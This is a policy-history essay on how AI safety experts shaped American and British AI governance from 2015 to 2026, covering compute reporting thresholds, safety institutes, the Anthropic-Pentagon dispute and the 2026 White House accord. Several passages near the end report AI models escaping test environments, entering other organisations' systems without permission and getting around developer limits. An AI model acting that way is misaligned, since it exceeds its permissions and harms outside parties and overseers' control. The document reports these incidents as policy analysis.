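OpenAI released its chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. A year later, the British and American governments were setting up institutes to test AI models for dangerous abilities, and the American government required developers of the country's largest models to report to it on them. Members of the AI safety community had proposed both kinds of measure. Like the Soviet and American physicists who already knew each other when Gorbachev came to power, they had built most of their organisations and contacts before leaders wanted their advice.

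### From Puerto Rico to Project Maven

Small groups had studied the risks of advanced AI since the early 2000s. The subject reached many mainstream AI researchers through a conference in Puerto Rico in January 2015, which led to an open letter on safe and beneficial AI with more than 8,000 signatures. Belfield (2020), in *Activism by the AI Community*, calls the conference a landmark. New organisations followed, including OpenAI, then a nonprofit, and research centres at Berkeley and Cambridge. In 2017 the British government founded a Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, which members of the community had proposed.

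Belfield worked at one of the Cambridge centres and was writing about colleagues. His "AI community" is also wider than the AI safety community, because it includes campaigners against autonomous weapons and employees of technology companies. The employees had the clearest victory. In April 2018, 3,000 Google staff signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and in June Google said it would not renew the contract.

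Belfield attributes this to scarcity. Skilled AI researchers were hard for Google to replace, so they could cause real problems for managers who ignored them. He describes military AI work as a game in which the government, the company's managers and its employees must all agree, and suggests that the government and managers had not realised the employees were players. But the Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, so the employees had far more effect on Google's decision than on the government's.

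### Haas's four criteria

Belfield thought that AI researchers met Haas's definition of an epistemic community and that Cross's conditions for persuasion were mostly favourable. However, researchers disagreed over whether to work with armed forces at all, and Belfield reported other scholars' doubts that the community was coherent enough on military AI to repeat what the arms controllers had done for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. By 2020 campaigners had got autonomous weapons onto the United Nations agenda but had not obtained a ban.

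Belfield asserts, but does not fully demonstrate, that AI researchers share causal beliefs and standards of evidence. The narrower AI safety community fits some of Haas's four criteria better than others. Its members clearly share the principled belief that preventing severe harm from AI deserves priority. They also share some causal beliefs, chiefly that models trained with more computation tend to become more capable and may become dangerous. But they disagree about whether the main threat is people misusing AI or AI escaping human control, and about how likely either is.

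The AI safety community's weakest point is its standards of validity. Hans Bethe and Edward Teller could argue over seismic records, but AI safety researchers had no agreed way to measure how dangerous a model was. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, admitted that the field lacked "a robust, comprehensive suite of evaluation methods". This also makes it hard to apply Haas's further test, that members would withdraw if anomalies undermined their beliefs, because many of those beliefs concern models nobody has built yet.

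The members had a common policy enterprise, but it was limited. Most wanted governments to monitor and test frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models. In March 2023 some of them signed an open letter asking developers to stop training more powerful models for six months, while others worked for the developers. *Frontier AI Regulation* had 24 authors, from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, universities and think tanks, and stated on its first page that they did not all endorse every claim.

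### The commission that feared losing to China

Officials also heard from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an expert group created by Congress in 2018 and chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. In its final report, in March 2021, the commission warned that the United States was not ready to compete with China in AI and might lose its lead. It recommended much more public money for research and faster adoption of AI by the armed forces and intelligence agencies.

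Unlike an open letter, the commission had a legal mandate, and it gave Congress draft legislation. It also started from a belief that most officials already held, which is one of Cross's conditions for persuasion. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a Washington advocacy group, notes that the commission asked for hundreds of millions of dollars in the 2022 defence authorisation act alone. EPIC objected that nothing in the programme held the companies receiving the money to account. It had earlier sued to open the commission's records and meetings to the public, and a federal judge ruled in its favour.

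The two groups overlapped. Eric Horvitz of Microsoft was a commissioner and co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. Another commissioner, Jason Matheny, founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, worked in Joe Biden's White House and became head of the RAND Corporation. The commission took the risks of military AI seriously enough to recommend that the United States publicly affirm that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons. The groups disagreed about which danger should take priority, and the disagreement mattered most when a safety measure might slow American companies down.

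To avoid the conflict, Matheny presented safety as an advantage. He told a House committee in *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Matheny, 2023) that a major AI accident could destroy the American lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power, and that safety could become a selling point for American AI.

### The window of 2023

ChatGPT gave officials direct experience of a technology that most had only read about. On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that he supported licences for powerful models. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, observed that his support for licences and independent audits matched what other experts had recommended (CNAS 2023).

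Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. The signers included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited AI researchers, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Because the statement proposed no policy, people who disagreed about a pause could sign it, and governments could agree with it without acting.

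Rishi Sunak, Britain's prime minister, responded publicly to the statement within days, and about a week after its publication he announced an international summit on AI safety. He had also met the heads of the same three companies on 24 May, and Britain had announced £100 million for an AI taskforce in April, before the statement. Sunak wanted Britain to lead on AI and would probably still have held some event on it without the statement, but that event might well have paid less attention to catastrophic risk. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) credits the statement and the summit with helping to make AI safety a legitimate policy subject in China too, though one that ranked below economic growth.

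### How proposals reached officials

One route into government was the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, which lets universities and nonprofits lend staff to federal agencies, often while continuing to pay them. According to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026), Matheny used the act to bring Benjamin Buchanan, a Georgetown professor who directed a programme at CSET, into the White House to work on AI policy. Buchanan later became the White House's special adviser on AI. Others came through fellowships. Lazzaro (2023), summarising a Politico investigation, reported that the foundation Open Philanthropy was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

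Think tanks supplied written proposals. In July 2023, for instance, CNAS (2023) advised the White House science office to track data centres that could train frontier models, and to have those centres check the identity of customers who wanted large amounts of computing power.

Unlike the others, the companies owned the models. Matheny told senators in *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that the expertise needed to assess AI was concentrated in private firms and had rarely served national security. Whereas scientists in the nuclear cases had needed a clearance to see what the government knew, officials now needed the companies to tell them what was happening, which gave the companies a place in nearly every discussion. In 2023 the White House negotiated directly with their chief executives, and in July seven companies made voluntary commitments on testing and security.

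Britain went furthest in turning outsiders into officials. Ian Hogarth, a technology investor who had just published a newspaper essay calling for the race to build superhuman AI to slow down, became chair of the taskforce in June 2023. Its advisory board included Bengio and Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher. Jade Leung, one of six lead authors on the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*, left OpenAI and became chief technology officer of the institute that grew out of the taskforce. Haas called this step institutionalisation. It usually follows a long period of outside advice, but in London it took only a few months.

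### The duty to report large models

One proposal is documented well enough to trace from start to finish. It would require developers to report to the government any model trained with more than a set amount of computation.

Training a model takes a huge number of additions and multiplications. A common rule of thumb estimates the total as six times the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values) times the number of words or word fragments it trains on. A model with a trillion parameters, trained on 17 trillion fragments, would need about 10²⁶ operations. Regulators like this measure because a company knows it before training, when nobody yet knows exactly what the model will be able to do. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) describes the measure as a simple but imprecise way to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

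Matheny proposed such a duty to a Senate subcommittee in April 2023. Four documents from that year show how the numbers developed.

| | Training runs and models | Computing clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Matheny, April | Over 10²⁷ bit operations, or 100 billion parameters | Over 1,000 AI chips |
| Matheny, June | Over 10²⁶ operations, or 100 billion parameters | Over 1,000 AI chips |
| Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, September | Over 10²⁶ operations | Over 10,000 advanced AI chips |
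| Executive order, October | Over 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | 10²⁰ operations a second |

The change between April and June is smaller than it looks. Under American export rules, the count of bit operations is the number of operations multiplied by the length of the numbers in bits. If Matheny counted the same way, 10²⁷ bit operations on 16-bit numbers is about 6 × 10²⁵ ordinary operations.

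In July Anderljung and colleagues made the fuller argument. They wanted safety standards, along with registration and reporting so that regulators could see what developers were doing. They also wanted some means of enforcement, possibly licences. They suggested using a very large amount of computation as an initial test for which models the rules should cover. In September Jeff Alstott, a RAND scientist who had also worked in Biden's White House, told senators that 10²⁶ operations was several times more than anyone had used.

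Biden signed the executive order on 30 October. It gave the commerce secretary 90 days to require reports from developers (Federal Register, 2023). Developers had to describe their current and planned training, their protections against theft, and the results of tests for dangerous abilities, including self-replication and help with biological weapons. As Matheny had suggested in April, the order relied on the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War, so Biden did not need a new law from Congress.

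The order was much weaker on clusters. Nvidia's leading AI chip at the time could perform one or two thousand trillion operations a second, depending on the precision of the calculation, so the threshold of 10²⁰ operations a second corresponded to 50,000 to 100,000 chips. Alstott had suggested 10,000 and Matheny 1,000. A cluster just below the threshold could in theory perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days, though in practice it would take several weeks.

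Senator Ted Cruz later claimed that the order contained all six of Alstott's recommendations. It covered many of the same subjects but required less. Alstott wanted an independent assessment of each frontier model, with the possibility of holding back unsafe ones, whereas the order only made companies report their own tests. It also made them describe whatever security measures they had against theft, but did not make such measures compulsory, as he had wanted. It mostly encouraged the screening of synthetic DNA, which he had also wanted to make compulsory, though it told agencies to make screening a condition of their research funding.

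RAND almost certainly helped write the order. In a letter, Cruz cited Politico's reports that RAND staff had given the White House substantial written drafts, especially for the section containing the reporting duty (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). RAND's spokesperson described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions. Cruz is a hostile source, but the two accounts differ only over how much RAND contributed.

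The reporting duty therefore passes the hoop test that the Franck Report failed, since the proposal came six months before the decision, and the matching legal basis and number are close to smoking-gun evidence. However, Matheny and Alstott had both recently left the White House, and officials there may have worked out some of these ideas with them before anyone testified. Without RAND, the White House would almost certainly still have issued an order on AI that autumn, but it might well have left reporting voluntary, as it had in July.

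The order's reporting threshold had little practical effect. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) notes that nobody had officially reported a model above the threshold by July 2024. In early 2025 there was still no known model above it. Companies did have to report their plans, but Donald Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the threshold arbitrary and notes that researchers are always looking for ways to train capable models with less computation. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) credits the order with showing that such reporting was feasible, although the government had no independent way to check what companies told it.

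### Summits, institutes and the 2024 memorandum

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including China, signed a declaration that frontier AI could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Sunak turned his taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, and Kamala Harris, the US vice-president, announced an American institute of the same name. Outside influence on these decisions is easy to see, because the governments published what they agreed and named many of the people they had recruited. The decisions also committed the governments to little, since neither institute could stop a company from releasing a model. In *The Role of AISIs in AI Governance*, Rob Reich, a Stanford political scientist on loan to the American institute, traced that institute's origins to the administration's talks with chief executives in 2023, so the companies helped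 to shape the body that would test them.

The more closed decisions brought fewer gains for safety as such. In October 2022, before ChatGPT, the Biden administration restricted sales of advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. A few officials prepared the rules, and the Washington Examiner quotes a description of Buchanan as "one of the key architects". Some AI safety researchers favoured the controls because they could limit who could train dangerous models. The National Security Commission had wanted tighter controls to preserve the American lead. Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety* describes the controls as mostly about competition with China, though they could also count as a safety measure. Experts from the community took part, but they were helping a government gain an advantage, as Leo Szilard did in 1939. The government would quite likely have imposed the controls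 for that advantage alone.

The October 2024 National Security Memorandum on AI is harder to judge, partly because some of it is secret. Biden's 2023 executive order had called for it, and National Security Council staff prepared it with the departments. It directed the armed forces and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster and to protect American AI from spies. It made the AI Safety Institute the government's main contact with companies on testing and gave it the task of seeking voluntary tests of at least two frontier models before their release.

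The safety community's influence is clearest in the institute's new role. Members of the community had wanted such an organisation, and some had joined it, and it now had a place in national security policy. Most of the rest of the memorandum is closer to the programme of Schmidt's commission. A framework published with it forbade agencies to use AI in ways that would remove human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Defense Department had made nearly the same promise in its 2022 nuclear review, so the rule was a smaller concession to people worried about AI than it appears.

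Little is publicly known about which outsiders saw drafts of the memorandum or what they changed. Biden's White House records do not open to freedom of information requests until January 2030, and the secret part may stay closed much longer. The overlap in people proves little beyond access. Buchanan was special adviser when the White House wrote both the order and the memorandum, but any views he shared with his former colleagues may date from before he met them.

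### The argument over donor-funded staff

Critics thought Open Philanthropy's money had given one view of AI too much weight. The foundation gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, nearly all of the centre's funding, and by Cruz's account gave RAND $16 million in 2023. The foundation's main funder, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, and Matheny had served on the trust that oversees the company. Cruz argued that large AI companies were using these connections to obtain rules that would keep out competitors. Politico's sources complained instead that the network was pushing Washington to concentrate on long-term dangers, a complaint Lazzaro repeats.

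In the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight called it a conflict of interest for such fellows to work on AI laws in Congress. The Horizon Institute, which ran the best-known fellowship, replied that it had no policy goals and did not screen applicants for their opinions. Buchanan said he had followed every ethics rule and "answered only to President Biden and the senior White House staff". He added that Trump had used the same law to hire AI experts.

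Cruz's version is weaker. The reporting duty applied to Anthropic and OpenAI before almost anyone else, which makes it an unlikely way to favour them. Anderljung and colleagues did accept, though, that regulation can strengthen established firms. There is no evidence that donors told Buchanan or Matheny what to think, and Matheny had worked on AI for American intelligence before CSET existed.

The complaint about undue weight is harder to answer. Horizon's reputation and funding could attract people who already worried about severe risks, even if it screened no one. Few congressional offices had their own specialists, so one technically trained fellow could frame a question for a senator who would hear no other expert that week. But people with other concerns had access too. According to the U.S. Senate (2023) record, Matheny appeared at a hearing that March with Suresh Venkatasubramanian,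 a computer scientist known for work on unfair algorithms, and Alexandra Reeve Givens, who runs a civil liberties group. Biden's order also dealt at length with discrimination, privacy and workers. The fellows seem to have helped put severe risks on the agenda without displacing the other subjects.

### Did rivalry with China sideline the community?

In *Existential Risk*, a thesis at William & Mary, Kalish (2025) asks why the AI safety movement failed to gain lasting influence in the United States and China between 2015 and 2024. He finds that the movement had many features of an epistemic community, but argues that both governments set its advice aside when it conflicted with their pursuit of power and technological dominance. In the United States, early interest in regulation under Biden gave way to political division, pressure for deregulation and a renewed wish to deploy AI for strategic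 advantage. In China, he thinks ideological control and national security took priority.

The thesis fits American officials' choices. They agreed to tests, reports and chip controls, none of which did much to slow American developers, but did not adopt licences or a pause, which might have let China catch up. The 2024 memorandum gave the safety institute a role in a policy meant mainly to keep the United States ahead.

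Rivalry with China explains the timing less well. Washington was already deeply worried about China in 2021, when Schmidt's commission reported, and in 2022, when it restricted chip sales, yet the safety community had its best year in 2023. Because the rivalry was just as strong during the community's successes, it cannot by itself account for the later losses. Two of the three American causes that Kalish names, political division and deregulation, are domestic, and Republicans had promised to repeal the order well before the 2024 election. A change of president explains the reversal more directly, as it did for American policy on nuclear testing in the 1990s.

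Rivalry with China did not always work against safety. CNAS (2025) found that catastrophic risk was the most prominent subject of American and Chinese diplomacy on AI, though it considered the American emphasis on that risk counterproductive. The chip controls show that a measure could pass more easily when it served both safety and rivalry.

Kalish compares two countries that are both in the rivalry, so he cannot show what governments do without it. Europe allows a rough version of the cross-country comparison Haas recommended. The European Union, which was further behind in AI and less preoccupied with beating China, passed a binding law in 2024 with a threshold of 10²⁵ operations, ten times stricter than Biden's. This supports Kalish. But Britain was not competing for first place either, and its government had taken in more of the community's experts than any other. By the end of 2024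 it had still not introduced a law to regulate frontier AI.

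## Washington and London since January 2025

Within days of taking office in January 2025, Donald Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and told officials to end all of the previous administration's measures to regulate advanced models. In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed the American AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a matching shift in emphasis from safety towards standards and innovation. In July the White House published a plan that treated AI as a "race to achieve global dominance" (Klare, 2026, *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*).

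By October 2026 the same administration was warning AI companies to promptly report dangerous behaviour by their models. Britain had kept its own institute and funded it much more generously, but still had no law on frontier AI.

### Mythos and the June order

Claude Mythos, which Anthropic released in April 2026, is very good at finding security flaws in software. Such a model can help a bank or hospital repair its systems, but it can also help an attacker break into them. Anthropic therefore initially gave it only to a limited group of organisations, according to Gizmodo. Klare lists three developments that made the administration reconsider its hands-off policy: Mythos, evidence of models getting around the limits their developers had set, and a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

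On 2 June Trump signed an order under which developers can submit their most capable models for secret government testing before release. The National Security Agency, which handles electronic intelligence, decides which models qualify. The House Republican Policy Committee's summary, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), lists stronger cyber defences and the protection of American technology among the order's aims. The tests measure cyber capability, which is only part of what safety researchers had asked governments to test.

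Developers do not have to take part, and the government has at most 30 days to test each model. An earlier draft allowed 90, according to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026). Trump rejected that draft because he thought it would stifle innovation, and according to media reports, David Sacks persuaded him to hold it back. Sacks, a venture capitalist, had stepped down as the White House's AI czar in March. He dropped his opposition once the period was cut to 30 days. If the reports are right, Sacks got the testing period cut by two-thirds after leaving the post, although Trump may have needed little persuading.

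Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the public version of the same model. It apparently acted because another company had warned it of a loophole in the models' restrictions. The Brennan Center points out that the secret testing process could not yet have been running. Сизов (2026) writes in *Новий «цар» ШІ Трампа вже пішов у відставку* that the directive in effect forced Anthropic to withdraw both models. The department lifted the directive by the end of June, after Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said he was satisfied with Anthropic's security plans. This was probably the government's most forceful action against a frontier model in these two years, and a company's tip seems to have influenced it more than any official assessment did.

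### CAISI and the White House

CAISI was the obvious body to assess such a loophole, but it had little money and no settled leadership. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors that autumn, 3,000 times CAISI's annual budget.

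In April 2026 the administration hired Collin Burns as director of CAISI and fired him within days. Сизов, citing The Washington Post, reports that officials pushed Burns out because he had worked at Anthropic, with which they were then in dispute. If so, they considered his loyalties before his competence, much as earlier officials had done with Bohr and Szilard. The next director, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. He resigned in July after about three months. Bennet (2026) reports in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, who heads CAISI's parent body, became acting director.

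CAISI had also stopped publishing, and it had still not resumed in November. In June The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause public reports on AI models while the government put the new order into effect. According to Gizmodo's summary, the officials were increasingly worried that models such as Mythos could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons. Secrecy has a real case, because a detailed account of what a model can break into is useful to attackers. But Ted Budd, a Republican senator, objected to the pause in a letter of 26 June (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). He noted that CAISI's public reports had exposed security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, and argued that open findings helped American researchers and companies. OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

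Meanwhile the White House was taking more control of CAISI. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which relays a report by The Information, says that in about April Lutnick had invited two White House officials to help manage CAISI: Michael Kratsios, who runs the science and technology office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House to report to the two men. A White House official blamed poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials described a looser arrangement to the Associated Press, in which CAISI's officials would report informally to a White House office. By then the centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

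Critics fear that the White House will alter or suppress findings that the technology industry dislikes. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. The President's Science Advisory Committee gained influence by moving into the White House, which gives this view some support. But its members could speak directly to Eisenhower, whereas CAISI's officials would report to two men who help run the policy.

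CAISI gained little prominence in the first months of White House involvement. In July the administration launched Gold Eagle, a programme to coordinate the repair of software flaws, but did not list CAISI among the participating agencies. The centre may still gain influence if the White House listens to it. But outsiders are unlikely to find out if the White House ignores its results, because the centre no longer publishes them.

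### Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon tested whether a supplier can impose limits that a government does not want. In early 2026 the armed forces were already using the company's Claude models, under contracts that ruled out their use for fully autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans.

The Defense Department, which the administration calls the Department of War, wanted Claude for "all lawful uses". It said it could not let a private company dictate how the military used its tools in a national security emergency, according to S&P Global. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, gave Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on 27 February to drop both prohibitions. He threatened to stop using Claude and to penalise the company further, according to ASIS International's *Anthropic Refuses Pentagon Demand to Remove AI Security and Safety Guardrails*.

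Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, refused the evening before the deadline. In the statement Anthropic published, he argued that current models were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons. He said the company had offered to work with the department to make them more reliable, and that the department had not accepted. The argument about reliability was technical, and an expert is well placed to make it. The objection to mass surveillance concerned civil liberties, where an AI company has no special authority.

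In a later statement, Anthropic said that operational decisions were the military's job and that it wanted no part in them. Its two exceptions concerned only "high-level usage areas". A general could reply that forbidding a category of use decides every operation in that category in advance.

On 27 February Trump told every federal agency "to IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology" (quoted in Reason, *Judge Rejects 'Orwellian Notion' That Anthropic Is a Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Hegseth declared the company a "supply chain risk". Anthropic sued over both actions and a further Hegseth directive that cut it off from military-related business (internetcases, *Court blocks federal crackdown on Anthropic*).

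Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures on 26 March. She wrote that if the government was worried about the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude" (Michigan Public, *Judge temporarily blocks Trump administration's Anthropic ban*, 2026). She thought the evidence strongly suggested that the official reasons were a pretext and the real motive was "unlawful retaliation" (Breaking Defense, 2026). According to the legal publisher Chambers, she thought Anthropic was likely to succeed on its free speech, due process and administrative law claims, and she suspended her order for seven days so that the government could appeal. The case was still in federal court in September, and many agencies were still using Claude.

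The ruling protected Anthropic from punishment but did not require the Pentagon to accept the company's terms. In early June, Trump signed a national security memorandum that lets the government end contracts with suppliers who repeatedly act against its policy. According to an analysis from Fudan University, the White House wanted to limit companies' freedom to interrupt or change their services during national security missions.

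The memorandum also bans using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" of Americans. This is narrower than a similar demand from Anthropic, because it does not rule out surveillance that the law might allow. The dispute was about that kind of surveillance, since the Pentagon had only ever asked for lawful uses.

Anthropic could withhold its product, but the Pentagon could look for other suppliers, as it had for Project Maven. Klare writes that AI experts soon realised other companies had, or would soon have, tools with abilities like Mythos's, so Anthropic's bargaining power was unlikely to last.

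### From the July appeals to the September accord

Experts made two large public appeals in July 2026. In one, more than 200 people, including Nobel laureates, AI researchers, nuclear specialists and religious leaders, met near Rome and called for a treaty against the "reckless integration" of AI into nuclear command systems. *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* (Clarke, 2026) reports that they also wanted to prevent AI systems from improving themselves automatically unless people could monitor and halt them.

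On 29 July more than 1,300 frontier AI developers and corporate leaders published "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that they "could be close to automating AI research", and that capabilities might then grow faster than people's ability to understand or control them. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to pace automated AI development. Clarke calls this request vague. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for the means to slow down but did not specify when anyone should use them.

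Many of the signers were building the technology they were worried about. They could have refused the work, but a company that slowed down alone would probably have fallen behind its competitors, and only governments could make all the companies slow down together.

Over the summer, companies also disclosed incidents involving AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got from a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Meta and OpenAI also disclosed incidents. The New York Times later reported that OpenAI's executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

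Trump's response was inconsistent. On 14 September he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press. About a week later he said the government would watch the industry "closely through the Department of Justice", as quoted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*. On 29 September he invited technology executives to the White House, where he and the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is his preferred name for AI).

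The accord asks each company that trains or deploys frontier models to set up four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they hack outside systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work;
3. an independent outside auditor or evaluator;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the other three and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

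This is close to how a large company checks its accounts, but unlike accounting rules, the accord has no legal force, though it mentions that laws might eventually follow. Trump called it "morally binding" and praised the industry's "tremendous self-policing". Amodei called it "a start", while Sacks wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). In legal terms, the United States was back to voluntary commitments, as in July 2023. By November the administration had not said how it would check whether the companies were keeping their word.

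### The members of the Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump announced an AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Three other officials lead it with him, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026): Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary. *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026) also lists the vice-president, the defence and Treasury secretaries and Sacks as members. None of the eight is an independent technical expert, nor were any of the executives who signed the accord.

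The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. At the same meeting it asked the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology for a report on AI risk. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) lists the report's three subjects as cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability". The third is closest to what the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" feared.

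The report gives scientists their best formal opportunity to influence the task force. If the council finishes within the 120 days, its advice will arrive in time, unlike the Franck Report, which came too late in 1945. But the council is not very independent of the people it advises. Trump re-established it in January 2025 with his science adviser, Kratsios, and his then AI adviser, Sacks, as co-chairs.

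The task force's leaders also warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or "inadequate corrective action" after incidents. Their first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is to build a system for companies to report breaches and other problems early. According to a White House account, the first meeting did not cover any new laws or rules. Companies may comply anyway, since they saw in June that the Commerce Department could force a model off the market at short notice.

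Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects Clayton to let the six companies form a self-regulatory organisation. Writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, he compares it to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had proposed a similar body in July. Nguyen warns that nobody will trust the companies if they both define safety and choose who judges their work. He wants a national laboratory or a similar research centre to help decide what to measure, and public-interest groups to have a formal role. Independent experts could have considerable influence in such a body by helping to write the tests, even without a say in whether a company releases a model.

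### Why the policy changed

The July appeals are unlikely to have been the main cause, because "Pacing the Frontier" had been public for nearly seven weeks when Trump called the fear of AI a hoax. Neither the accord nor the task force's announced agenda includes the international effort that the signers of "Pacing the Frontier" requested.

The incidents better explain the accord's content. Its clause about models that hack or enter outside systems closely matches what three of the signatories had just disclosed. Experts contributed to this evidence, since some of the incidents happened during model tests and became known only when companies reported them. But officials took little action on such risks until models had broken into other people's computers. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an advocacy group called the Alliance for Secure AI Action, had told The New York Times in February that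 politics was moving his way "mostly because the capabilities are increasing". His explanation is fairly convincing because a campaigner would have reason to credit his own work instead.

Public opinion probably mattered too. The Associated Press describes growing public anxiety about out-of-control AI agents, and congressional elections were due five weeks after the accord, so Trump had a political reason to be seen doing something. The effect of public opinion is hard to separate from that of the incidents, which caused much of the anxiety.

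Company leaders seem to have had the most influence over the form of the response. They were present when Trump signed the accord, which left them to police themselves. They did not all want the same thing, since Amodei was the industry's most prominent advocate of slowing frontier development. But an accord that all six would sign could hardly require much more than the least willing would accept.

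Safety researchers had supplied some of the accord's ideas. Its third layer is a voluntary version of the independent assessments that Jeff Alstott of RAND proposed in 2023. Without this earlier work, Trump would probably still have signed an accord with the companies in September 2026, though it might have included less about outside evaluators. Even that difference is uncertain, because independent auditors are common in business regulation and officials could have borrowed the idea from there.

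### Britain's institute and Burnham's speech

British experts had a more secure position. In February 2025 the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute but continued to fund it. The Associated Press puts its budget at about $80 million a year. Jade Leung, the institute's chief technology officer, also became the prime minister's AI adviser in 2025, which gave her the kind of direct access that CAISI's officials lacked.

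The British institute has outlasted two changes of prime minister, one of which also brought a different party to power. Haas's theory predicts this persistence once experts hold official posts, but a single election was enough to change the American institute's name and mission. The British institute has not yet faced a government that disliked its work, because ministers from both parties have wanted it.

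Its experts have given ministers a source of information about frontier models besides the companies that make them, but its testing still depends on those companies' consent.

The experts may also have influenced what ministers say. On 30 November 2026 Andy Burnham, the prime minister, called on countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. He warned that the world could be near a point where AI improves itself without human direction. In the announcement *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the Prime Minister's Office said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses of AI.

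Burnham's warning closely resembles the one in "Pacing the Frontier", but 1,300 developers had by then said much the same in public, so the similarity does not show that the institute persuaded him. With a large budget and an adviser in Downing Street, the institute could easily have raised the subject with him earlier, but outsiders cannot tell because ministers do not normally publish the advice they receive.

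Burnham will also chair a new Cabinet committee on AI. The committee could matter more than the speech, because a prime minister can use it to settle disagreements between departments that want AI investment and those worried about security. Cabinet committees consist of ministers, so the institute's experts can advise the committee but will not make its decisions.

Expert access has made the least difference to the law. In its 2024 election manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful models. In September 2026 a parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill, but Burnham indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*. A British law would apply mainly to American companies, whose own government had just chosen self-regulation, and ministers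 had reason to worry about losing investment. The Manchester Compact avoids that problem for now, but it needs Washington's agreement to have much effect.

The institute's experts cannot campaign for the bill either, because British civil servants have to stay out of political arguments. Several people who could have made the best-informed public case for a law gave up the freedom to do so when they joined the government.

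## Experts and the Chinese leadership, 1985 to 2026

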